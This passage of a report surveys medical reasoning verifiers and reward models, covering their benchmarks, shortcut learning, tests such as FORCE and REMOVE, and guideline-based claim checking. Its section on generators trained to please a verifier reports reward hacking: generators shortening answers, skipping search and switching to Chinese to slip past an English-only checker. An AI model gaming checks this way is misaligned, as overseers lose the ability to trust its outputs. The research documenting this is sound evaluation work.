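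MedPRMBench's verifier adds the least overall. Zheng and colleagues tested it with three generators on MedQA and MedMCQA, and score-weighted voting beat self-consistency in all six settings, by 0.24 to 1.10 points. Only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Best-of-N selection with the verifier did worse than self-consistency in five of the six settings. With Meerkat on MedQA, it lowered accuracy from 75.81% to 70.07%.

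### Why good selection does not prove good detection

MedPRMBench's verifier scores higher than Med-PRM at finding errors but helps less in choosing answers. Its PRMScore is 86.6, compared with 56.1 for Med-PRM. With the same three generators, it adds 0.2 to 1.1 points to voting on MedQA, while Med-PRM adds 3.4 to 4.3. The comparison isn't controlled, because each study drew its own traces and Med-PRM had its documents when choosing answers but not when finding errors. The difference is still large enough to show that a developer can't infer one ability from the other.

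A verifier can do well at choosing answers without detecting any errors in reasoning, because researchers grade its choices by the final answer alone. Suppose a verifier identified cefalexin as the correct answer and gave a high score to every trace that ended there. It would choose correctly, but it would also give a high score to the trace that rejects trimethoprim on the false claim that it damages the fetus's hearing. Med-PRM's training may encourage something similar, since the judge that labelled the steps in its training data had to reject any explanation that didn't match the correct answer.

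Selection also hides false alarms, since lowering every score by the same proportion doesn't change which answer is chosen. If the verifier in the six-trace example halved its scores, score-weighted voting would still choose cefalexin, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag all six traces.

A verifier can also find planted errors well and still add little to voting. When all of a generator's traces for a question agree, no scores can change the answer. On the remaining questions, the verifier has to detect the generator's own mistakes, which may look more plausible than planted ones. If it misses them, most traces get scores close to 1, and score-weighted voting becomes almost the same as an ordinary vote. Best-of-N then depends on tiny differences, such as 0.998 against 0.997, that may be unrelated to which trace is right. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but confirming it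 would require their verifier's scores on natural traces whose steps physicians had labelled.

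## Whether the verifier checks the reasoning or relies on shortcuts

A verifier can do well in tests without checking any reasoning if something else in its input predicts the label. It can answer the question itself and compare its answer with the trace's, or it can learn which questions are hard, as described earlier. It can also learn that wrong traces tend to be long, badly formatted or written in the style of a particular generator. These shortcuts can fail when a different generator writes the traces, and a generator can learn to exploit them when developers use the verifier's scores as a reward.

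### What can replace the reasoning

A verifier can catch most wrong answers by solving the question itself and comparing answers. Suppose it answers 85% of four-option questions correctly and flags every trace whose answer differs from its own. If its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's and spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will choose the same wrong answer only 5% of the time when the generator is wrong. It would then flag 95% of traces with wrong answers and 15% of those with right answers, without reading the reasoning. Med-TIV's critique of the cisplatin trace appears to use this shortcut, since it mostly solved the question again.

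Training labels from the answer key encourage the verifier to rely on shortcuts, because the question and the final answer together determine the label. A verifier with enough medical knowledge could predict the label without checking the reasoning steps.

Shortcuts based on length, format and style require even less medical knowledge. A generator may hedge, restart and write more when it is uncertain, so a verifier can learn to treat length as a sign of error. If most of the wrong traces in the training set come from one weak generator, the verifier may be able to identify them by the phrases that generator often uses. This would fail when a strong generator made a mistake in fluent, tidy prose.

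### Changing or removing the final answer

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that edit the answer in a trace without changing the reasoning. FORCE replaces the final answer of every trace with the correct one, in standard wording. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Each trace keeps its original label, so a trace that originally ended in a wrong answer still counts as wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should separate right from wrong traces about as well as it did before the edits.

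The team tested seven existing detectors, all of which compare ten sampled responses to the same question. Two, exact-match repetition and a rescaled semantic entropy, measure how much the responses agree. Four look for similar or contradictory text. The seventh, RACE, is supposed to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Five models generated the responses: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3 70B, Nemotron 30B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

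None of the four question sets was medical. BBH-Tracking covers who holds which object after a series of swaps, MATH-500 covers competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. CausalT5K covers cause and effect and includes some medical cases, but the team used only its questions on the environment and climate.

The table gives some of the AUROCs, with FORCE first and REMOVE second. TRACT is the team's own detector.

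| Questions and generator | RACE | Semantic entropy | Sentence similarity | TRACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Tracking, Gemma | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| BBH-Tracking, Nemotron | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| BBH-Tracking, Nova Pro | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| GPQA Diamond, Gemma | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
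| MATH-500, Nemotron | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.63 |

RACE had the largest gap between the two tests, 49 percentage points on BBH-Tracking with Nemotron. Semantic entropy and exact-match repetition scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE in all 20 combinations of generator and question set. This is expected because both methods only compare answers, and FORCE makes all ten answers identical. The sentence-similarity detector's score hardly changed on BBH-Tracking, but a stable score alone doesn't make a detector good, and this one was close to guessing to begin with.

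The result for RACE is more surprising. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it to catch cases where the answers agree but the reasoning behind them doesn't. RACE adds up four scores:

- how often the sampled reasoning contradicts the main reasoning
- how much the answers vary
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
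- what share of the names in the full reasoning are missing from a short summary of it

On general-knowledge questions, the first score alone did about as well as all four together for some generators, and Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the reasoning matters. But the first score compares summaries written by a small model that is given the final answer along with the reasoning, so changing the answer may also change the summary. Their labels also came from comparing the final answer with the correct one, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the scores depended on the reasoning or the answer.

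FORCE has a weakness as a test of medical verifiers. If a trace argues for trimethoprim but its last line is changed to name cefalexin, that line no longer follows from the reasoning, and a good verifier should lower its score. A process reward model such as Med-PRM reads from left to right, so changing the last line can't affect its scores for earlier steps, and it would pass much of the test automatically. FORCE would reveal more about outcome reward models and Med-TIV, which give their verdict after reading the whole trace.

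### How much the wording alone can predict

TRACT uses eleven simple measurements of the ten traces, in three groups.

| Group | What TRACT measures |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Question marks per step, words per step, and the share of steps no longer than the one before |
| Structure | Whether words such as "maybe" and "however" become more frequent, whether step lengths become more uneven, the number of steps in the longest trace, the share of steps with a colon, and the length of the longest step |
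| Content | How much the traces' vocabulary differs halfway through and at the end, and how often neighbouring steps repeat a name |

Colons and one long step lower the error score, and everything else raises it. The weights are fixed, so TRACT needs no training on right and wrong traces. If w is the average number of words per step, then:

score = structure + (1 − α) × (coherence + content), where α = exp(−(w − 28)² / 100)

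The last two groups drop out when steps average 28 words, because a question in flowing prose may be part of a careful explanation rather than a sign of confusion.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found that TRACT was stable in more settings than any other detector. Some of this stability is by design, since TRACT discards the answer announcements before measuring anything. But with GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.81 on the unaltered traces to 0.69 under FORCE and 0.70 under REMOVE. Perhaps the program that deletes announcements misses some of the forms they take in math.

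TRACT reached an AUROC of 0.84 without checking any facts or inferences. Zollicoffer and colleagues present the hesitant wording it picks up as useful information that other detectors overlook, but this is a warning for anyone training a verifier, because the verifier could get much of its score from the same wording. TRACT also depends heavily on differences between samples, so it would probably miss many confidently wrong answers. The team acknowledges that passing FORCE and REMOVE doesn't prove that a detector verifies the steps.

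The final answers also contain useful information. On unaltered traces, combining TRACT with the best partner method for each generator raised the average AUROC by 5 to 20 points. The most reliable partners were exact-match repetition and semantic entropy. A developer who only wants to predict wrong answers has no reason to ignore the final answers.

### Medical traces with unchanged answers

The closest medical test of whether verifiers check the reasoning uses corrupted traces that still end in the right answer. Zheng and colleagues selected 700 of these from MedPRMBench, all with low severity scores. Eight of nine frontier models had a lower PRMScore on them than on the full test set. The average drop was 1.5 points, and the largest drops were 3.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.4.

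This fits the idea that a wrong final answer helps models find errors, but the evidence is weak. The severity score depends partly on the share of steps that are wrong, and PRMScore falls when errors are rarer. If GPT-5.4 kept the same error recall and false-alarm rate while the share of wrong steps fell from 37% to 30%, its PRMScore would drop by about 1.7 points. The subset also contains only questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong on all eight attempts, so the cases may be harder. MedGuard showed the opposite pattern, with better results when the answer hadn't changed. All nine models were general-purpose models following instructions, so their results don't show what a trained verifier relies on.

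In another experiment on MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues kept each trace but replaced the question and options with those of another case from the same dataset, matched for length. Nearly every step should then have lacked support, because the trace described a different patient. Yet 97% of the trained verifier's step labels stayed the same. The published figures imply that the share was about 98% for traces that were originally correct.

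The verifier evidently makes little use of the case, even for errors that depend on the patient's circumstances. The labels didn't change for 96.6% of steps that ignored the patient's context and 92.7% of steps with a missing safety check. Confirming that a finding is invented requires comparing it with the case, so the verifier probably relies heavily on clues within the trace to reach its 86% recall for invented findings.

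The verifier's weakness on mismatched questions is partly understandable, since its training included none. Traces also often restate the case in their first steps, and the verifier may check later steps against that restatement. But the same weakness would help a trace pass if it misreported the case at the start and then reasoned consistently.

The same experiment is evidence against the answer shortcut, at least for this verifier. Correct traces average 8.4 steps, so if the verifier had answered the new question and flagged each final step that disagreed with its answer, about 12% of the labels in those traces would have changed. Only about 2% did. Different verifiers may therefore use different shortcuts. Med-TIV appears to answer the question again, while MedPRMBench's verifier appears to judge the text of the trace with almost no use of the question.

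### Controls a developer can run

A developer can measure several shortcuts by training copies of the verifier on inputs with parts removed, keeping the same labels and the same split by question.

| Control | What the model receives | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Question and options | It predicts the labels better than chance |
| Question and answer | Question, options and final answer | It does nearly as well as the full verifier |
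| Wording only | Length, number of steps, hedging words | It does nearly as well as the full verifier |
| Swapped question | The trace with another patient's case | The full verifier's scores hardly change |
| New generator | Traces from a generator left out of training | The full verifier's accuracy falls sharply |

Suppose the full verifier has an AUROC of 0.85, a copy that sees only the question has 0.65, and a copy that sees the question and answer has 0.82. Seeing the reasoning then adds only about 0.03, so the 0.85 is not evidence that the verifier checks the reasoning. The small gap doesn't prove that the full verifier uses the answer, since it might reach a similar score in another way. Zheng and colleagues report neither control.

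The last two controls test the finished verifier and need more care. A new generator may write in a different style and also make errors that are harder to find. One way to separate these effects is to have several generators rewrite the same trace while a physician checks that the medical content hasn't changed. If the verifier's score still changes, the wording is responsible.

Comparing traces within one question removes any benefit from guessing difficulty. The developer can calculate the AUROC for each question that has both right and wrong traces, then average the results. For example, an easy question might have three right traces and one wrong, and a hard question one right and three wrong. A verifier that gives every trace 0.9 on the easy question and 0.2 on the hard one has an overall AUROC of 0.75, but its AUROC within each question is 0.5 because all the scores are tied.

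A verifier could still pass that test by using the right answer instead of checking the reasoning. The strictest comparison uses two traces with the same question and the same final answer, where only one contains a false step, such as the claim that trimethoprim damages the fetus's hearing. The answer key can't show which trace has the false step, and planting an error may leave signs of editing that the verifier could pick up. The best pairs would therefore be unedited traces that physicians have read step by step.

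### Generators trained to please a verifier

Ordinary tests use reasoning traces that were not written to fool the verifier. But when developers use the verifier's score as a reward, training reinforces anything that raises the score, such as leaving out doubtful steps.

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, studied this with checkers that compare claims with retrieved documents. These aren't verifiers of exam reasoning, but the training problem is similar. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to search medical texts and answer questions from patients and the research literature. The checker split each answer into claims and labelled every claim as supported, neutral or contradicted. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward was:

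reward = base × (1 + φ)

The base measures how well the answer matches a reference answer. φ is the average score of the claims. A supported claim scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. Full support doubles the reward, while an answer with only neutral claims gets just the base.

One checker, which used the token probabilities of the medical model Meditron-3-8B, labelled 97% to 99% of claims as neutral. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse. Because φ was close to zero for every answer, the checker gave the generator almost nothing to learn from, although a distilled version of the same model judged such claims with 81% accuracy. One cause was that the system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, often just a sentence or two. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims labelled as supported from 0% to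 36%. A small classifier trained on clinical text labelled 54% as supported without this change.

GPT-4o-mini supported far more claims, and with it as the checker, the generator found one shortcut after another:

1. Answers shrank from 394 characters to 130 on average, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer that the checker can contradict. A penalty for very short answers brought the average back to 216.
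2. The generator then stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
3. Under limits on how often it could search and check, it switched to Chinese, which the checker's English-only instructions didn't cover. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker with a moderate support rate trains a better generator than one with a high rate, but the evidence is thin. Similarity to the physicians' reference answers was 0.600 with the small classifier and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, from a single training run each. Ji and colleagues accept that the gap may be noise. The collapsed checker, which had almost no influence on the reward, reached 0.599. With a different generator, the small classifier supported 85% of claims and the series of shortcuts didn't appear.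 The shortcuts are well documented, though, and neither checker's accuracy on ordinary test claims would have predicted them.

A generator can also exploit rewards that come from the answer key. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions. The models had to put their reasoning in one marked section and their answer in another. Sometimes they just stated the answer in the reasoning section. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, one response named ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment and gave no reason. In other cases they put the reasoning outside its section.

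The reward gave 1 point for a correct answer in the right format. It subtracted a penalty if the reasoning section closely resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is", and another if too much text came before that section. The table shows how often responses broke these rules on 200 questions from each test set.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 60% | 57% |
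| Trained without the penalties | 23% | 45% |
| Trained with the penalties | 5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 3% | 30% |
| Trained without the penalties | 11% | 32% |
| Trained with the penalties | 6% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, they roughly halved the violations on MedQA but didn't help on the unfamiliar questions, where accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. The violation rate is based on the same kind of rules as the penalties, so a model could lower it by writing plausible filler in the right place. When Bin Tarek and Beheshti asked 15 people to compare the penalised Llama with the untrained one, the participants preferred the penalised version more than five times as often, even though it broke the rules slightly more on MedQA.

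Penalising a model for writing that it used a shortcut can also hide the problem, because the model may learn to use the shortcut without mentioning it.

### A verifier that simply answers better

One could reply that the shortcut works. If a verifier knows more medicine than the generator, its disagreement is a good reason to distrust a trace, whether or not it checked the steps. If the verifier answers 85% of questions correctly, the generator answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they're right about 97.5% of the time when their answers agree. Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different mistakes, which gives that assumption some support, but real mistakes are partly shared, so the true figure would be lower.

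This is a fair reply if the only goal is to catch wrong answers. But a developer with such a verifier could also use it to answer the questions directly and get 85% right. The verifier's advantage disappears with a stronger generator. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the verifier would still flag 15% of the right answers, and at most about a quarter of the flagged answers would actually be wrong.

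A verifier that only answers the question itself and compares its answer with the trace's can't detect a false step in a trace that reaches the right answer. A physician who trusted its approval might repeat the false claim to a patient. When the verifier does flag a trace, the disagreement between answers doesn't show which step went wrong. If it has learned the same falsehood as the generator, their answers will agree and it won't flag the trace, even if an earlier step contradicts the conclusion.

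## From exam questions to clinical questions

There is little direct evidence on whether a verifier trained on exam questions would work on the questions that hospital clinicians and patients ask. The most direct test applied Med-PRM to open-ended diagnosis, but it used complete cases and measured only how well the verifier chose among answers. Studies of cardiology guidelines and of AI-written clinical text are closer to hospital work, but neither used a verifier trained on exam questions.

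### What changes outside the exam

| Exam question | Clinical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case contains everything needed for the answer | Important facts may be missing | The exam says that the pregnant woman with a bladder infection has no allergies. In a clinic, perhaps nobody has asked. |
| One keyed answer | Several defensible answers | Cefalexin is the best of the four options. Without the options, amoxicillin might be just as good if the bacteria are sensitive to it. |
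| Fairly stable textbook facts | Guidelines that change over time and between places | A hospital where many infections resist cefalexin may recommend another drug first. |
| The right option is enough | Advice can be wrong because of what it leaves out | The answer names a suitable drug but doesn't tell the woman to come back if she develops a fever. |

A verifier trained on exam questions gets almost no practice with missing information. When a case is incomplete, the best response may be to ask about allergies or wait for a test result, but a trace that ended that way would match none of the options, so it would be labeled wrong under the answer key. Incomplete cases are hard for generators too. According to Yun and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy can drop significantly when AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, turns MedQA questions into a sequence of decisions.

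Omissions are hard to flag because a process reward model scores only the steps an answer contains. MedPRMBench's verifier missed nearly a third of these errors even when a later step depended on the omitted safety check. If an answer ends without a warning, the verifier has no later step to mark.

### How much reasoning the exams require

Many exam questions don't require much reasoning. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained a small classifier to separate questions that need several steps of reasoning from those that mainly require recalling a fact. The classifier put only 32.8% of 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks in the reasoning group.

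| Benchmark | Questions that need multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 65.4% |
| MMLU, health and biology | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 4.2% |

The classifier matched MedXpertQA's labels on 81% of test questions, about as often as a medical annotator did. Using word count alone matched 72% of the labels, so the classifier may partly be detecting long patient descriptions.

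A verifier trained mainly on MedMCQA would mostly learn to check single facts. Med-PRM has less of this problem because most of its training questions come from MedQA. If its training questions have the same mix as the test sets, about 58% of them need reasoning.

Models do worse on the reasoning questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 77.0% of the knowledge questions right and 68.9% of the reasoning ones. Part of this gap comes from the mix of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, the hardest of the larger sets, supplies 40% of the reasoning questions and only 9% of the knowledge questions. Within MedXpertQA, o4-mini did slightly better on reasoning (45.0% against 41.7%).

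Clinicians' questions may also include a wrong guess, which exam questions seldom do. In a related test, Thapa and colleagues started each model's response with a wrong answer and an expression of uncertainty. The accuracy of MedReason, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. A verifier in a clinic would have to reject traces that argue fluently from a wrong answer, and traces sampled on exam questions probably include few of those.

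### Med-PRM on open-ended diagnosis

Yun and colleagues tested Med-PRM on two sets of cases with no answer options: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) case reports mentioned earlier, and about 214 cases adapted from MedQA. For each case, the verifier picked the best of 64 traces. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Generator and cases | Voting alone | Verifier trained on soft rollout labels | Med-PRM |
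|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NEJM | 49.2 | 51.7 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 75.2 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| UltraMedical-8B, NEJM | 49.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedQA | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.1 |

Med-PRM beat voting in all four comparisons, so its training carried over to questions without options. On the MedQA cases, it gained only three answers with Llama and one with UltraMedical. With UltraMedical's traces, Med-PRM also did no better than the verifier trained on soft rollout labels. Yun and colleagues argue that voting is less suited to open-ended questions, which have no fixed options to count, so verifiers should be more useful there. The larger gains on the case reports fit this argument, but they rest on few cases.

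The test leaves out most of what makes clinical questions different. In the original AgentClinic, a model has to question a simulated patient and order tests. Yun and colleagues supplied all the findings at once, partly to save computation. They graded only the name of the diagnosis, so an unsafe treatment or a missing check couldn't affect the score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers and had also labelled Med-PRM's training steps, so an error in its knowledge of a disease could have affected both the labels and the grades. The test also doesn't measure error recall or the false-alarm rate, because the verifier only had to choose among traces.

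### Checking claims against cardiology guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often a verifier is right when it objects to a clinical claim. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred of the questions describe patients from published case reports, and the other 60 ask for facts. Their system works in five stages:

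1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences.
2. GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into single claims.
3. A search finds the five closest guideline passages for each general medical claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new answer, for up to three rounds.

The team ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers. On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The team audited all of them by hand, and an internist confirmed the ones they classed as true hallucinations.

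| Result of the audit | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the verifier's refutations were correct, depending on the search set-up. If the other edition is out of date, a cardiologist would probably want those 37 claims flagged too, which would bring the overall figure to 53%. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so its false-alarm rate was only about 2%. But because false claims were rare, even that rate produced about as many false alarms as correct flags.

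After correction, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. The number of wrong claims fell by about 83%, from 284 to 49. Masimov and colleagues report a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare the 284 wrong claims before correction with the 32 wrong answers after it. The corrections introduced 17 of the 49 remaining wrong claims. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake, 15 were wrong after rewriting.

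The 1.7% also seems to leave out errors that the verifier accepted, since the team counted only claims the verifier still refuted at the end. To estimate how many errors the verifier missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample included extra claims that a second verifier had disputed, and adjusting for this gave an error rate of 3.2%. At that rate, about 450 of the accepted claims would be wrong, more than the 284 that the verifier caught. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 95 to 963), but the true share of answers with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

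The second verifier, GPT-5.4, checked all 606 claims that the first had refuted and 300 that it had accepted. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of these claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 also refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 mistakes. If the system had flagged only the claims that both refuted, 61% of its flags would have been correct instead of 47%, but it would have missed 50 of those hallucinations.

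Both verifiers were general models following instructions and had not been trained to check medical claims, so these figures don't show how a trained verifier would perform. Training might well help, since the trained verifier outperformed GPT-5.4 on MedPRMBench by raising fewer false alarms. But exam questions seldom teach a verifier which edition of a guideline applies, or that "should be considered" is weaker than "is recommended". A trained verifier in the same system would still have to work from five short passages, and its false alarms would still trigger harmful rewrites. The system can also check only the claims in an answer, so nothing would prompt it to add a missing warning.

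### Fewer and subtler errors

The best generators now make few mistakes on exams. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, last updated its *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026. OpenAI's o1 scores 96.5%, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 96.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, which generated the training traces for MedS3, scores 62.6%. Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because almost all of them score above 95%. Many of the remaining mistakes may come from the flawed questions described earlier.

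High exam scores don't guarantee equally good answers to open-ended questions. heise online's *Medicine* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared general models with specialised clinical tools. On MedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, scored 89.6%. On HealthBench, the set of health conversations, Claude scored 77.0 out of 100 and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 on MedQA but well behind it on HealthBench. OpenEvidence has called for the study to be retracted, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the methods, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals.

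In the cardiology audit, Masimov and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's 59 distinct hallucinations by type, which gives an idea of the mistakes a strong generator still makes.

| Type of error | Claims |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 |
| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 14 |
| Wrong formal class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 |
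| Citation of a guideline passage that doesn't contain the claim | 6 |

The mistakes the verifier accepted were similar. In two answers, for example, the threshold for a certain type of rapid heart rhythm was 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

A weak generator's traces will train a verifier on much cruder mistakes. To catch the wrong heart rate, the verifier would have to recall the exact threshold or look it up. MedPRMBench's verifier caught nearly all planted wrong numbers, but a patient's case doesn't usually include guideline thresholds to compare a number with. A simpler tool may suit these errors better. Masimov and colleagues suggest a program that compares the numbers and recommendation verbs in a claim with those in the retrieved passage, and estimate that it would have caught four of the five accepted errors.

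### MedVAL and synthetic errors in clinical text

MedVAL, which Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trains an evaluator on clinical text instead of exam reasoning. The evaluator compares an AI-written text, such as a summary of a radiology report, with its source and grades the risk from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Levels 3 and 4 count as unsafe. The training data needs no labels from physicians:

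1. GPT-4o writes a faithful text, unless the dataset already has one from an expert. It also writes a version with errors of a randomly chosen severity δ, which is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.
2. GPT-4o then grades the severity of the errors in both texts. Call the grade v for the faithful text and w for the altered one.
3. The system keeps the pair if 1 − [v² + (w − δ)² + (w − v − δ)²] / 6 is at least 0.9.
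4. The evaluator trains on the remaining texts, with GPT-4o's grades as labels.

The formula gives 1 when the grades match the intended severities exactly, and small disagreements lower the score only slightly. Suppose GPT-4o planted a mild error (δ = 0.33) and then graded both texts 0. The pair would score 1 − (0 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 6 = 0.96 and stay in the training set, where it would train the evaluator to treat the altered text as harmless. The filter still removed 43% of the 2,000 training examples, and the evaluators trained on the rest did better than those trained on the full set.

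For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 texts from six tasks without being told which had planted errors. Three tasks were in the training data, and three were new: explaining radiology findings to patients, translating hospital summaries into Spanish, and turning doctor-patient conversations into notes. The table shows how well five models separated safe from unsafe texts before and after training.

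| Model | Unsafe texts flagged: before | After | Safe texts wrongly flagged: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 92% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 79% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 84% | 36% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 85% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 79% | 14% | 9% |

The average F1 rose from 66% to 83%, but much of that gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which had flagged almost nothing before training. Without that model, the average rose from 79% to 83%. The other four models all raised fewer false alarms after training. But GPT-4o also missed more of the unsafe texts, which a hospital might not accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

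The training partly carried over to new tasks. On the harder job of choosing among the four risk levels, GPT-4o improved on all three new tasks. Qwen3 4B improved on two but got worse on the conversation notes, where its F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Aali and colleagues also tested MEDEC, a separate benchmark for finding errors in medical text, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%.

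On 90 texts graded by several physicians, GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a margin of 0.05 in F1. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The figures also imply that about 56% of the test texts were unsafe, because the team had asked for errors in most of them. In ordinary use, fewer texts would be unsafe, so a much smaller share of the flags would be correct.

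Unlike an exam verifier, MedVAL is explicitly trained to look for omissions, and missing claims made up 14% of the errors that physicians marked. But it can only detect omissions of information that is in the source. If nobody asked the patient about allergies, a summary that doesn't mention them is faithful to the conversation.

In one task, the source was only a patient's question about a medication, so the evaluator had to judge the answer from its own knowledge, much as an exam verifier without documents does. Training still raised Qwen3 4B's F1 for the four risk levels from 0.36 to 0.56.

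### Gaps in documents and languages

A verifier that retrieves documents is limited by what its collection contains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Med-TIV's PubMed abstracts and textbooks may lack recent findings, information on rare diseases, and regional guidelines. Med-PRM's collection does include clinical guidelines and texts on rare diseases, but a guideline helps only if it is the edition in use where the patient is treated.

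Even a carefully built collection can lead a verifier to reject sound advice. Masimov and colleagues checked the tables and figures in theirs by hand against the original guidelines, but their verifier still refuted 18 distinct claims that another source supported. Eleven of these were weakened in rewriting until the verifier no longer refuted them. The best search set-up looked only in the relevant section of the relevant guideline and caught 47 of the 59 distinct hallucinations, compared with 42 for the simplest set-up. But the relevant section was known because the team had written each question from a particular section, and a clinician's question wouldn't come with that information.

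Neither Med-PRM nor Med-TIV can indicate that it found no evidence, because both have only two labels, right and wrong. A Med-PRM score near 0.5 could mean that the documents are inconclusive, but Med-PRM wasn't trained with a label for that case, so a developer would have to test that interpretation.

Both verifiers were also trained and tested only on English questions. This matters for safety as well as access, since the generator that Ji and colleagues trained got around its checker by switching to Chinese. On MedVAL's translation task, which offers a little evidence from another language, training raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.44 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.43 to 0.39. However, the task compares a Spanish translation with an English source, so it doesn't show whether a verifier could judge medical reasoning written in Spanish.

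### Testing in clinical use

A prospective test would put a trained verifier into clinical work and record what happens. The studies of Med-PRM, Med-TIV and MedVAL report no such test. Aali and colleagues recommend prospective studies, and the survey *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists real-world deployment studies among the field's open challenges.

The first such study could avoid any risk to patients by running the verifier in the background, where its flags wouldn't affect care. Physicians would review random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, including what the answers left out, to estimate the verifier's error recall and false-alarm rate on real questions. If both were good enough, a trial could then give the flags to some physicians and not to others. It would need to measure how many errors each group caught, how much time each group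 spent, and whether physicians who had the flags became less careful with answers the verifier had passed.
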